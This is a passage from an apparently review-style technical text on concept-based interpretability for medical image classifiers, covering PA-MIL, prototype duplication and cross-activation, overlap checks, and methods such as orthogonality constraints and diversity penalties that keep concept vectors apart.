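Establishing what one cluster meant took pathologists, a re-examination of the patches and hundreds of patients. Some researchers prefer to start with concepts whose meaning is already known. Yang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *PA-MIL*, object that prototypes usually come from clustering and "lack explicit semantic meaning". People may later recognize a tissue pattern in some prototypes, but Yang and colleagues consider explanations based on such patterns less reliable than ones based on established medical features.

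PA-MIL starts from a list of visible tissue features, such as keratinization and gland formation. A large language model proposes the features and describes what they look like, and experts correct the result. Another network, CONCH, converts the descriptions and the image patches into embeddings that can be compared. PA-MIL uses these embeddings to find the patches that match each description, and gives the slide one score per feature. A linear classifier then predicts the type of cancer from the scores. During training, measurements of gene activity provide guidance about which features to expect.

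Using named features did not reduce accuracy. The table compares how well PA-MIL, plain attention pooling, and Panther (a method based on clustered prototypes) distinguish two types of lung cancer. All three used CONCH's image embeddings, and both PA-MIL and this version of Panther used a linear classifier.

| Method | Accuracy, same data source | Accuracy, other data source |
|---|---|---|
| PA-MIL | 94.7% | 92.6% |
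| Attention pooling | 94.2% | 92.0% |
| Panther | 92.3% | 89.9% |

*Label-free concept based multiple instance learning for gigapixel histopathology* (Sun, Tessier and colleagues, 2025) introduces Concept MIL, which also defines its concepts in words. Yang and colleagues cite that paper and caution that ready-made networks for comparing text and images are limited in recognizing cancer features. PA-MIL therefore trains an additional layer to match descriptions with patches.

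However, a score may not measure the feature it is named after. PA-MIL learns its scores while learning to predict the type of cancer, so a score can come to encode the diagnosis. With one common activation function, this happened to the scores for "papillary structures" and "keratinization". A doctor who saw a high keratinization score might think the network had found keratin, when the score partly reflected the network's predicted diagnosis.

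Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling the scores within each slide to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and saw no sign of it in the rescaled scores. But rescaling discards the scores' absolute levels. For example, three features with raw scores of 1, 2 and 3 in one slide and 11, 12 and 13 in another would have rescaled scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 in both. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, a rescaled score measures how important a feature is relative to the others in the same slide, and does not directly indicate whether the feature is present.

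The main argument for unnamed concepts is that they can reveal features missing from a fixed list, as Gamble and colleagues' mucus clusters did. Wulczyn and colleagues' clusters reproduced far more of the variation in risk scores than the clinical features did, and led to TAF. This comparison somewhat understates what named features can do, because the clinical records were coarse and lacked several known warning signs, including tumor budding. A detailed list of tissue features would probably have scored higher than the clinical features' 0.18.

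Lists of medical features can also omit technical faults such as blur. Pathologists described one of Wulczyn and colleagues' ten most useful clusters as out-of-focus regions, mostly of low-grade tumor. This cluster was associated with lower risk scores in the first group of patients.

Names given to clusters afterwards can fail to distinguish them. The pathologists described two other clusters in nearly the same way, as mostly low-grade tumor forming small tubes, with mature scar-like tissue. But in the regression, one cluster had more than twice the weight of the other for the first group, and more than seven times the weight for the second. The pathologists may have missed a visible difference, or their standard form may have had no place to record it.

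The two approaches can also work together. In *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, Krogue, Azizi and colleagues (2023) started with six known features, then searched 200 clusters for the five that added most to the prediction. At a second hospital, adding the clusters raised the AUROC from 0.716 to 0.740, although the confidence interval for the gain just included zero. Two pathologists then had to describe only these five clusters, which seemed to add something to the known features.

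Krogue and colleagues also found that an early version of their model predicted a higher probability of lymph node spread for slides scanned after a certain date, even among patients without known spread. They examined the slides, scanning records and technical data but could not find out what had changed. If a concept vector responded to such a signal, specialists looking at its exemplars might see only ordinary tumor tissue and name the vector after that tissue.

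## Why concept vectors overlap and cross-activate

In the study by Wulczyn and colleagues, pathologists described two clusters in nearly the same words, although the regression gave the clusters very different weights. Galleries can look this similar for several reasons, not all of which mean that a vector is redundant. The table shows how the vectors respond in four situations, with tumor glands and immune cells as the two themes.

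| Situation | Patch with only glands | Patch with only immune cells | Patch with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates: both vectors stand for glands | Both high | Both low | Both high |
| Cross-activation: the vectors stand for different themes but lie close together | Gland vector high, the other raised | Immune-cell vector high, the other raised | Both high |
| One vector with two themes | High | High | High |
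| Co-occurrence: two accurate vectors | Only the gland vector high | Only the immune-cell vector high | Both high |

The last column is the same for every pair of vectors, so patches that contain both themes cannot show which situation applies.

Researchers often use the term "prototype collapse" for duplicate prototypes, but its meaning varies. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for prototypes that concentrate on the same region of the image. In the anomaly detection work that Le and colleagues review, it means that a few dominant prototypes crowd out the rest.

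### Two numerical examples

Suppose the gland vector is c₁ = (1, 0) and the immune-cell vector is c₂ = (0.8, 0.6). Both have length one. A patch with only glands has the embedding (1, 0), and its activations are

for c₁: 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

for c₂: 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8

The gland patch contains no immune cells, but it activates the immune-cell vector strongly because the two concept vectors point in similar directions. This overlap can also put the wrong patches in a gallery. A patch with a few faint immune cells might have the embedding (0.4, 0.3), which points in the same direction as c₂ but is half as long. Its activation for c₂ is 0.5, so the gland patch ranks above it in the immune-cell gallery.

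If the immune-cell vector is instead (0, 1), it is orthogonal to c₁, meaning at a right angle to it. The gland patch then scores 1 on c₁ and 0 on the immune-cell vector, so the cross-activation is gone. A patch with equal amounts of both themes, at (0.71, 0.71), still scores 0.71 on both vectors, which is correct because both themes are present.

### Why training produces duplicates

The classification loss depends only on the class scores, so it does not matter to the loss whether ten different prototypes or ten copies of one produced them. Copies can even lower the loss. In the two-species example above, species A's prototypes had activations of 6 and 4, species B's had 1 and 2, and the scores were 8.5 and −2. If A's second prototype became a copy of its first, the scores would be

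score for A = 6 + 6 − 0.5 × (1 + 2) = 10.5

score for B = 1 + 2 − 0.5 × (6 + 6) = −3

The gap between the species grows from 10.5 to 13.5. Training therefore pushes every prototype of a class toward the most informative region. A prototype for a second region lowers the loss more than another prototype for the first only if the first region is missing or ambiguous in enough of the images.

ProtoPNet's separation cost does not prevent prototypes of the same class from becoming near-copies, because it acts only between classes. Projection can make these near-copies identical. If two prototypes of a class have the same nearest training embedding, projection moves both onto it.

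Jia and colleagues trace the problem to neural collapse, the tendency of each class's embeddings to move toward their average late in training. Classification is easier when members of a class are close together and the classes are far apart. If the embeddings of all locations in a class's images approached one point, all of that class's prototypes would end up there too.

Their claim that this outcome is a "geometric inevitability" is too strong. If collapse were complete, the network would represent all regions of an image identically, so no region could be more informative than another. Networks trained to the usual stopping point can also keep their prototypes distinct, as the bird experiment below shows. The theory is more convincing as an account of how training pushes networks toward collapse.

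### Duplicates in breast histopathology

In *Pseudo-class part prototype networks for interpretable breast cancer classification*, Choukali, Chehel Amirani and colleagues (2024) found severe duplication in a ProtoPNet they trained to tell benign from malignant breast tumors. The training data came from BreakHis, a collection of microscope images from 82 patients. They used the 1,995 images at the lowest magnification and removed 426 that three pathologists considered mislabeled.

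On one of the dataset's five standard splits, they tried one, two and ten prototypes per class. Accuracy was about 85% in each case. Calling every image malignant would have been right about 67% of the time on the cleaned collection, so the network had learned something useful for the task. The prototypes, however, were poor:

- With one prototype per class, the malignant prototype showed medically irrelevant tissue.
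- With two per class, three of the four prototypes were irrelevant.
- With ten per class, eight of the ten were duplicates, leaving only two distinct prototypes per class. The malignant ones were still irrelevant.

A doctor who saw ten matching prototypes might count them as ten pieces of evidence when there were at most two. Adding prototypes did not help the network find the tissue a pathologist would use.

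The duplicate count comes from a single split, and prototype relevance varied greatly between training runs. Choukali and colleagues trained the same network three times and had pathologists rate the prototypes' relevance, with 100% meaning completely relevant. The malignant prototypes scored 4%, 63% and 71%. The irrelevant prototypes may therefore reflect an unlucky run, although such large variation between runs is itself a problem with the method.

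Choukali and colleagues attribute both faults to the small number of classes. With only two classes, one simple difference may be enough to separate them, even if it lies in the background, and the network doesn't have to learn any others. They tested this on bird photographs. A ProtoPNet trained on two species had only two distinct prototypes per class, both irrelevant, and the rest were duplicates. A ProtoPNet trained on 50 species had no duplicates, and its prototypes were fairly relevant. The second network was also trained on many more photographs, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of classes. But the result is worrying for medicine, where many classifiers have only two classes.

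### More vectors than themes

Users usually choose the number of vectors before training, without knowing how many themes there are. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this choice in a prototype network for birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers. The prototypes generally showed meaningful parts when there were one, three or five per class, but with ten, a few showed areas of little relevance, including background. The paper suggests that each class has only a limited number of distinctive regions. Surplus prototypes can therefore end up showing background, as well as duplicating other prototypes.

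Clustering can split a common theme for a different reason. K-means minimizes the total squared distance between patches and their centers, so a small reduction for each of many patches can outweigh a larger reduction for each of a few. Suppose a slide collection contains 10,000 patches of ordinary connective tissue, and splitting them between two centers would lower each patch's squared distance by 0.1, or 1,000 in total. Giving a separate center to 200 patches with a rare growth pattern might lower each patch's squared distance by 4, or 800 in total. The extra center would go to the connective tissue, which would then have two vectors, while the rare pattern would have none.

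Clustering each slide separately also creates duplicate concept vectors, because most slides contain some of the same tissues. *A Prototype-Guided Coarse Annotations Refining Approach for Whole Slide Images* (2025) reports that prototypes from individual slides tend to be redundant and to represent the tissue incompletely. If each of 100 slides contributes one vector for fat, the combined set has 100 fat vectors.

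### What embeddings have in common

Two vectors can also look similar because all embeddings are similar. Stained tissue patches share a pink and purple palette, a magnification and often a scanner, and an encoder may represent these shared properties with large numbers. Suppose every embedding has a 3 in its first position, glands add a 1 in the second, and immune cells add a 1 in the third:

glands = (3, 1, 0)

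immune cells = (3, 0, 1)

The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 9 / 10, or 0.9, although the parts that distinguish the themes are orthogonal. Removing the shared 3 lowers the similarity to 0 but leaves the squared distance between the vectors at 2, so a shared component affects cosine similarity more than distance. A shared component can also make an inner-product activation high for every patch, so that only the differences between patches are informative. The sparse autoencoder formula above first subtracts a learned constant from the embedding, which can remove much of the shared component.

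### Themes that occur together

Some concept vectors overlap because the features they represent occur together in the tissue or disease. If immune cells nearly always surround a certain tumor, few patches show one without the other, so the training data gives the model little basis for separating them. In a sparse autoencoder, the sparsity penalty even favors a single vector for both.

Co-occurrence also causes problems for losses that push classes apart. ProtoPNet was designed for images with one label each, but a chest X-ray can show both an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs. Wienholt and colleagues consider this one reason why ProtoPNet performed poorly on chest X-rays. The same region may be valid evidence for both findings, but the separation cost pushes it away from the prototypes of one because it supports the other. They also suspect that prototypes for rare findings such as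 fractures collapsed onto background patterns instead of settling on the right regions. In their tests, the network classified almost every image as positive for most findings and almost every image as negative for fracture.

### Entangled vectors for labeled concepts

A concept activation vector gets its name from labeled images, but a vector learned from images labeled "red" may also represent something else that red objects have in common. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call this entanglement in *Explaining Explainability*. They define a vector for one concept as entangled with a second concept if every example of the second concept has a higher activation than every image without it. Real vectors rarely separate images this cleanly, so Nicolson and colleagues use the average cosine similarity between vectors to look for entanglement.

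One experiment used three versions of a dataset of generated images of simple shapes, with a network trained on each. In the first version, all combinations of color, shape and texture were equally common, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. In the second, only triangles could be red, though triangles could also have other colors, and the similarity became slightly positive. In the third, red and triangle always occurred together, and their vectors were almost as similar to each other as repeated versions of the same vector. Both labels applied to the same shapes in that version, so neither fully described its vector.

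Vectors for concepts that exclude each other had negative similarities. An object in these images has only one color, so the vector for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

Entanglement can make a concept look important when it isn't. Nicolson and colleagues used the test that Gamble and colleagues applied to breast cancer, which measures how often a small step along a concept vector raises a class's score. The class was "striped triangles", so only stripes and triangles should have mattered. Only those two concepts had consistently high results for the network trained on the first version, but red also scored high for the second network.

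That network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used color. The network did not need red to classify these images, but red could still have contributed to the score, since every red shape in its training data was a triangle. Either way, the test cannot separate the effects of red and triangles.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found the same pattern in photographs of celebrities, where attributes that often occur together, such as smiling and high cheekbones, had similar vectors. Researchers usually train each vector separately, so nothing in training keeps them apart. Editing an image by adding the "necktie" vector to the model's internal representation of it may also add a mustache, because men in the photographs often have both.

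Nicolson and colleagues found a different kind of overlap in skin images, which came from the comparison images. They learned vectors for clinical features, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, from a network that detects melanoma. These two features have opposite meanings, so their vectors should have been dissimilar. But with comparison images that experts had labeled as lacking visible vessels, the vector for regular vessels had a similarity of 0.11 to the one for irregular vessels and zero or negative similarity to all the others.

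Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared comparison images caused this. Both vectors point away from images without vessels, so both may partly represent the presence of vessels. With random comparison images the pattern disappeared, but the vectors for clinical features then identified those features with only 50% to 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could give meaningful results.

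### How duplicates distort weights

Overlap is especially harmful when people interpret a model by its weights. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, for example, represents each prediction as a weighted sum of concepts. Suppose two concept vectors are identical, so that both have the activation a on every patch. With weights of 5 and −3, they contribute

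5a − 3a = 2a

With weights of 1 and 1, they contribute

a + a = 2a

The two pairs of weights give the same prediction for every image but imply different explanations. The first pair implies that one concept strongly supports the diagnosis and the other counts against it, while the second implies that both support it mildly. No amount of data can show which pair is right, so only the sum of the two weights is meaningful.

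A penalty on the size of the weights narrows the choice of weights but does not determine them uniquely. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute values, it is 8 for the pair (5, −3) and 2 for (1, 1). However, it is also 2 for (2, 0) and (0, 2), so training could make either copy look irrelevant. Nearly identical vectors cause almost the same problem. With activations of 2 and 1.9, the weights (5, −3) give 4.3 and (1, 1) give 3.9, a difference that may be too small to detect with a small dataset.

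This matters in practice when an expert rejects a theme by removing one of its two copies, because the effect depends on the copies' weights and on which one is removed. Suppose both activations are 2 and the total contribution is 4. With weights of 1 and 1, removing either copy reduces the contribution to 2, so the unwanted theme still influences the prediction. With weights of 5 and −3, removing the first copy changes the contribution to −6, while removing the second raises it to 10.

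Duplicate concepts also distort importance rankings. If four copies share an importance of 0.4 equally, each gets 0.1 and ranks below a separate concept with an importance of 0.15. People who inspect only the highest-ranked concepts might then miss the most important theme.

### Checking the angle between vectors

The cheapest check is cosine similarity, which needs only the vectors:

cosine similarity = ⟨c₁, c₂⟩ / (‖c₁‖ ‖c₂‖)

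Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for orthogonal vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For the first pair of vectors in this section, it is 0.8. Erogullari and colleagues score a set of vectors by subtracting the average absolute similarity from 1, so higher scores mean better separation. The average can hide a duplicate. If a vector has one exact copy and is orthogonal to eight others, it still gets a high score of 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. Each vector's highest similarity to any other vector is more useful for finding copies.

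Two concept vectors can be highly similar because of what all embeddings share, as in the example with the 3s. Low similarity also doesn't prove that two vectors represent different themes. In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) learned several vectors for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, each from a different batch of 500 chest X-rays. Vectors from the same dataset had an average similarity of only about 0.27, and vectors from two different datasets only 0.10.

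Each batch adds its own random error to the vector. When Maksudov and colleagues averaged several vectors, much of the error canceled out, and the similarity rose to 0.97 within the first dataset and 0.41 between the two datasets. In a space with this many dimensions, comparisons with random vectors gave values near 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so even 0.10 is unlikely to be chance. A fixed threshold such as 0.8 would miss all of these pairs except the averaged vectors from the same dataset.

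Orthogonal prototypes can also respond to the same part of an image. OPAL assigns each prototype its own axis in the network's output, so the prototypes are orthogonal by construction. To measure whether they use different parts of the image, Carretero and colleagues count the distinct locations at which the prototypes of a class reach their highest activation:

spatial collapse = 1 − (distinct locations − 1) / (prototypes − 1)

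If five prototypes reach their maximum at only two locations, the score is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. Without a mechanism that makes prototypes compete for locations, the average score was between 0.72 and 0.94 on the five datasets. Although the axes were orthogonal, the learned layer that computes the value on each axis from the encoder's output can produce nearly the same value for two of them.

This score uses only the location of the maximum, and one location may contain two different features. *LPD* (2025), a method for outlining tissue types in pathology images, instead compares whole activation maps. It scales each map so its values add up to 1, then measures how much the two scaled maps differ.

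### Checking galleries and activations

Gallery overlap compares the exemplars directly, usually with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both sets. Two galleries of ten patches each that share six contain 10 + 10 − 6 = 14 distinct patches, so their overlap is 6/14, or about 0.43. *ProteinPNet* (2025) uses the index to compare the 100 cells that different explanation methods rank as most relevant.

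Two nearly identical vectors can still have different galleries if the tiny differences between them change the order of the top patches. If 300 patches show mucus about equally clearly and each gallery contains effectively a random ten of them, the two galleries would share an average of 10 × 10 / 300 = 1/3 of a patch. Comparing the top 300 patches for each vector would reveal the duplication. Showing only one patch per patient can also hide it, since each vector may select a different patch from the same patient. It is therefore better to calculate the overlap before applying that limit.

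High overlap can also be misleading. If the clearest examples of glands contain many immune cells, accurate vectors for the two concepts may have much the same gallery.

The third check is the correlation between the vectors' activations across many patches. It is 1 if the activations rise and fall together in exact proportion, and near 0 if they have no linear relationship. Correlation covers the whole range of activations, including the ordinary patches that a gallery leaves out. A component that is the same in every patch does not affect it. If the amounts of glands and immune cells vary independently, the vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have uncorrelated activations even though their cosine similarity is 0.9.

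Conversely, orthogonal vectors such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) can have perfectly correlated activations. If patches with more glands always have proportionally more immune cells, the correlation is 1, although the cosine similarity is 0 and both vectors are accurate. Correlation therefore cannot distinguish two vectors for the same concept from vectors for two concepts that occur together. It can also be low when both vectors respond to the same rare theme, because a few hundred patches have little effect on a correlation calculated over millions.

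All three checks compare pairs of vectors, so none can detect a single vector with two themes. A gallery with patches from several activation levels is more likely to show the second theme. To distinguish cross-activation from co-occurrence, researchers need patches that contain only one of the themes. A specialist might select 50 patches with glands and no immune cells, and the researchers would then check whether the immune-cell vector is more active on them than on patches with neither theme. This test is impossible if the two themes always occur together in the available data, as red and triangle do in Nicolson and colleagues' third dataset.

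## Ways to keep concept vectors apart

Researchers can check concept vectors for overlap after training, or try to prevent it with a separation mechanism, which is a loss term, constraint or network design that makes the vectors differ from one another. Some mechanisms act on the vectors themselves, and others act on where in an image the vectors respond. None acts directly on the patches a person sees in the gallery, so vectors that are far apart can still have patches that look alike.

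### Penalizing similar vectors

The pairwise term that Yeh and colleagues use is the average inner product over all pairs of different concept vectors, and training tries to make it small. For m vectors of length one, multiplying out the squared length of their total gives

‖c₁ + c₂ + … + c_m‖² = m + Σ ⟨cᵢ, cⱼ⟩, over all i ≠ j

The m comes from each vector's inner product with itself. The sum over pairs is therefore the squared length of the total, minus m, and it reaches its minimum of −m whenever the vectors add up to zero. This can happen even when some vectors are duplicates, as with a, a, −a and −a.

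The table compares this arrangement with three others. Each pair counts twice, so every sum has 12 terms.

| Four vectors of length one | Sum of inner products | Sum of squared inner products |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies: a, a, a, a | 12 | 12 |
| Two pairs of copies: a, a, −a, −a | −4 | 12 |
| Evenly spread, with −1/3 for every pair | −4 | 1.33 |
| All orthogonal | 0 | 0 |

By the first measure, two pairs of copies are as good as any arrangement can be, and better than four orthogonal vectors. The rest of Yeh and colleagues' objective makes this arrangement unlikely, because it pulls each vector toward real patches and there may be none near −a. But the term depends only on the total, so in other arrangements, too, the other vectors in the set can offset two copies.

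In the experiment with 50 kinds of animals, some vectors were near-copies of each other despite the pairwise term. Whenever two vectors had an inner product above 0.95, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 18 degrees, Yeh and colleagues removed one of them. This reduced the set from 70 vectors to 53, a cut of almost a quarter.

Squaring the inner products solves the problem with opposite vectors. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-driven fusion of pathology and spatial transcriptomics for interpretable survival prediction*, use such a penalty in PathoSpatial, a network that predicts how breast cancer patients will fare from slides and from gene activity measured at points on the same tissue. For prototypes p_u and p_v, the penalty is

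Σ (cosine similarity of p_u and p_v)², over all u ≠ v

This penalty is zero only if all the prototypes are orthogonal. It penalizes the most similar pairs most heavily, since a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.81 and a similarity of 0.1 adds only 0.01.

A value of zero is possible only if there are at least as many dimensions as vectors. PathoSpatial meets this condition easily, with 12 tissue prototypes of 512 numbers each. PICASSO's dictionary has 40,960 vectors of 1,280 numbers, so they can't all be orthogonal to each other. When vectors outnumber dimensions like this, a set with duplicates can again reach the minimum. In two dimensions, for example, the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1) have a sum of squares of 4. Four directions spaced 45 degrees apart have the same sum, and no arrangement has a lower one.

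It is hard to tell how much the penalty contributes to PathoSpatial, because the main ablation removes prototype learning, not just the penalty. The paper also defines the penalty as a sum in one place and as an average in another. With 12 prototypes, the average is 144 times smaller than the sum.

### Penalizing overlapping activation maps

A penalty can also act on where prototypes respond. *LPD* outlines tumor, connective tissue, lymphocytes and dead tissue in pathology images, and learns from labels that apply to the whole image. For each prototype, it takes the cosine similarity at every location assigned to the prototype's class. It then converts these similarities into shares that add up to 1, using exponentials as in attention pooling. For two prototypes of the same class with shares u(x) and v(x) at location x, the difference between the maps is

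J = Σ (u(x) − v(x)) × log(u(x) / v(x)), over all locations x

The penalty is the average of exp(−J) over all pairs of prototypes in the class. Identical maps have J = 0 and a penalty of 1. Suppose there are two locations. One prototype has similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other has 0.1 and 0.9. Their shares are (0.69, 0.31) and (0.31, 0.69), so J is about 0.61 and the penalty falls to 0.54.

The table shows LPD's accuracy for different penalty weights. Accuracy here is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over the four tissue types.

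| Weight of the penalty | 3 prototypes per class | 10 prototypes per class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.54% | 70.79% |
| 0.25 | 70.28% | 71.83% |
| 0.50 | 70.83% | 71.96% |
| 0.75 | 69.30% | 71.34% |

Increasing the number of prototypes from three to ten adds only 0.25 points without the penalty, but 1.13 points with a penalty weight of 0.50. This fits the paper's explanation that the extra prototypes were mostly redundant until the penalty separated them. With three prototypes, the penalty's effect is inconsistent. Too much separation can also worsen results for individual tissue types. With ten prototypes, raising the weight from 0 to 0.75 lowered the result for dead tissue from 68.51% to 65.93%, although it improved the result for lymphocytes from 65.67% to 69.36%.

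These gains are small, and the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs. It also does not measure how much the maps overlap with and without the penalty. As evidence of diversity, it compares heatmaps from LPD with those from an earlier clustering-based method, but other differences between the two methods could explain why the heatmaps differ.

*CountXplain* (2025) compares a cell-counting prototype network with and without a diversity loss, though only through example images. The patches closest to different prototypes overlapped substantially without the loss, while adding it made the prototypes respond to different parts of the data.

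### Orthogonal prototypes by constraint

A constraint rules out similar vectors, which a penalty only discourages. Jia and colleagues require the prototypes of each class to have length one and be orthogonal to one another at every step of training. The set of all such groups of vectors is the Stiefel manifold.

Ordinary gradient descent would violate the constraint, so each update ends with a correction. Suppose the first prototype is (1, 0), and an update moves the second from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8). The correction subtracts the part that points along the first prototype, which leaves (0, 0.8), and rescales the result to (0, 1). The two prototypes therefore stay at a right angle, however strongly the classification loss pulls them together.

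Orthogonality does not determine which directions the prototypes take. Jia and colleagues use the squared inner product as the activation, and for a single location with equal weights, the sum of these squares stays the same if all the prototypes of a class rotate together. Take a patch with the embedding (0.6, 0.8), where the first number measures glands and the second immune cells:

- The prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1) have activations of 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1.
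- The prototypes (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) have activations of 0.98 and 0.02, which also add up to 1.

Both pairs are orthogonal and give the same score, but only the first pair separates the two themes. The gallery of (−0.71, 0.71) would be especially confusing. Squaring removes the minus sign, so a patch with only glands and a patch with only immune cells both have an activation of 0.5, while a patch with equal amounts of both has an activation of 0.

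The full model is less ambiguous than this example because it learns a weight for each prototype and matches each one at its own best location. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that some ambiguity remains. To reduce it, they combine the hard constraint on the vectors with two soft penalties on the activation maps. One makes each map more concentrated, and the other lowers the cosine similarity between maps.

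With one of the encoders, the method classified 88.4% of bird photographs correctly, compared with 84.0% for ProtoPNet. Removing the orthogonality constraint lowered its accuracy to 85.2%. It also lowered consistency, a score for how reliably a prototype points to the same body part in different images, from 76.8 to 65.0. Removing the overlap penalty had much less effect, lowering accuracy to 88.1% and consistency to 74.6.

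### Competition for locations

Carretero and colleagues found with OPAL's fixed axes that orthogonality is not enough. OPAL scores a class by how evenly its prototypes respond. If a class has five prototypes and all respond equally, the cosine similarity to the class's reference vector is 1. If only one responds, it is 1/√5, or about 0.45. This rewards the network for using all five, but five equally strong responses to the same bird's head would score just as high.

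OPAL prevents this with competition at each location. If G_k is the raw value of prototype k at a location, its activation there is

A_k = exp(G_k) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂) + … + exp(G_K))

The sum covers the prototypes of all classes. With three prototypes, raw values of 4, 1 and 0 at a location become activations of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, while raw values of 4, 4 and 0 become 0.50, 0.50 and 0.01. Two prototypes therefore cannot both have a high activation at the same location, which favors prototypes that activate at different locations.

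The table shows the effect on the spatial collapse score, which is 0 when all the prototypes of a class peak at different locations.

| Dataset | Collapse without competition | Collapse with competition | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.77 | 0.02 | 82.0% | 85.6% |
| Cars | 0.79 | 0.01 | 85.5% | 90.3% |
| Pets | 0.93 | 0.01 | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Dogs | 0.94 | 0.05 | 87.2% | 86.9% |
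| Flowers | 0.72 | under 0.01 | 94.0% | 96.1% |

For pets and dogs, nearly all the prototypes of a class peaked at one location without competition, yet accuracy was about the same as with competition. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that prototypes are distinct.

The low collapse scores result partly from the design, because the competition acts directly on what the score measures. Two neighboring grid cells also count as different locations, even if both lie on the same wing. Consistency is a more independent test. Adding the competition and the rule that each prototype uses only its best location raised consistency from 40.3 to 50.5 on birds. This score cannot be compared with Jia and colleagues' 76.8, because the two papers report very different scores for ProtoPNet on the same dataset, 28.3 and 56.0.

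### A separate attention head for each prototype

In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) give each prototype of a class its own version of the image. Their network, DAPL, has ten attention heads. Each head computes a new embedding for every location as a weighted average of information from the whole image, with its own learned weights. Each bird species has ten prototypes, one per head, and the classifier compares each prototype only with the output of its own head.

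Two heads can still learn the same thing. Lin and Wright say that the design alone does not guarantee distinct prototypes, because several heads may settle on a feature that is especially useful for classification, such as the wings. They therefore add a contrastive loss, which for each head is

max(0, margin − similarity to its own prototype + similarity to another head's prototype)

With a margin of 1, similarities of 5 and 4.5 give a loss of 0.5, while 5 and 3 give no loss.

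Lin and Wright evaluate the prototypes with two scores based on labeled body parts. Coverage is high if most prototypes lie on some part of the bird and most parts have a prototype. Diversity is high if prototypes on the same part do not cover the same pixels and the prototypes are spread evenly over the parts. PixPNet, by Carmichael and colleagues, is a network with small receptive fields. ProtoPShare lets species share prototypes.

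| Network | Diversity | Coverage | Birds classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixPNet | 0.450 | 0.250 | 76.68% |
| DAPL trained with bird outlines | 0.427 | 0.596 | 81.69% |
| DAPL | 0.277 | 0.589 | 81.57% |
| ProtoPShare | 0.184 | 0.594 | 74.40% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.152 | 0.443 | 76.13% |

Attention heads and the contrastive loss raised Diversity by 0.125 over ProtoPNet. Training with outlines, which penalizes responses to the background, raised it by another 0.150. More than half of the improvement therefore came from extra annotations, which would be expensive to obtain for tissue. PixPNet had the highest Diversity and the lowest Coverage, so its prototypes were distinct but represented few recognizable parts.

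The contrastive loss works best at a moderate weight. Coverage was 0.523 with a weight of 0.01, 0.600 with a weight of 0.5, and between 0.434 and 0.579 with weights of 1 or more. Lin and Wright suggest that too high a weight forces prototypes into representations that do not match natural visual patterns.

Attention heads also make the highlighted locations harder to interpret. Because a head mixes information from the whole image, two prototypes could peak at different locations while relying on the same feature. Diversity compares the highlighted pixels, so it would not detect this.

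### Whitening for skin lesions

Orthogonal vectors can still have correlated activations if their themes tend to occur together. Whitening removes this correlation by subtracting the average from the embeddings and then transforming them so that, across the training data, every dimension has the same variance and no two dimensions are correlated. Hou, Xu and Chen (2024) applied whitening to photographs of skin in *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis*. After whitening, they used images labeled with named concepts, such as irregular streaks, to find a rotation that aligns each of the first few dimensions with one concept.

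Earlier versions of concept whitening worked on natural photographs, most of which show only one important concept. A skin lesion often shows several at once, so the whole image is a poor example of any of them. Hou and colleagues first train a network to predict the concepts, then use its activation maps to select the relevant region for each concept. On Derm7pt, a set of 827 images of moles and melanomas, this raised the average AUROC for detecting concepts from 0.748 to 0.774.

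Whitening lowered diagnostic performance only slightly. The AUROC on Derm7pt was 0.886, compared with 0.895 for an ordinary network and 0.865 for the earlier form of whitening. On SkinCon, a larger set of skin images, the AUROCs were 0.805, 0.809 and 0.795, respectively.

### Are soft penalties too weak?

Jia and colleagues argue that only a hard constraint can prevent duplicates, because soft penalties are "systematically overpowered" by the classification loss. This is plausible when the penalty's weight is small. For example, if copying a prototype lowers the classification loss by 0.05 and raises the weighted penalty by 0.02, training will produce the copy. Tripling the weight would raise the penalty to 0.06 and reverse the result, so whether a penalty is overpowered depends on its weight.

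The 17 near-copies in Yeh and colleagues' experiment support the critics, although the pairwise term used there has the particular flaw described above. LPD's gains and CountXplain's comparison are evidence against the critics. The results of LPD and of Lin and Wright also suggest that a very large weight causes too much separation, which reduces performance or coverage.

Jia and colleagues' ablation compares the constraint with no constraint, so it does not show whether the constraint works better than a soft orthogonality penalty in the same network. Their comparison with TesNet, which they list among the networks using soft penalties, is closer to that test, but the two networks also differ in other ways. On birds, TesNet had an accuracy of 86.2% and a consistency of 61.5, both lower than their own method's. In Carretero and colleagues' tests on cars, TesNet scored 92.6% and OPAL, which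 has fixed orthogonal axes, scored 90.3%.

The evidence also comes from different kinds of images:

| Method | What it keeps apart | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | Vectors, on average | Artificial shapes, animals, film reviews |
| Liu and colleagues | Vectors, pair by pair | Breast cancer tissue |
| *LPD* | Activation maps | Pathology images |
| *CountXplain* | Prototypes, through a diversity loss | Images of cells |
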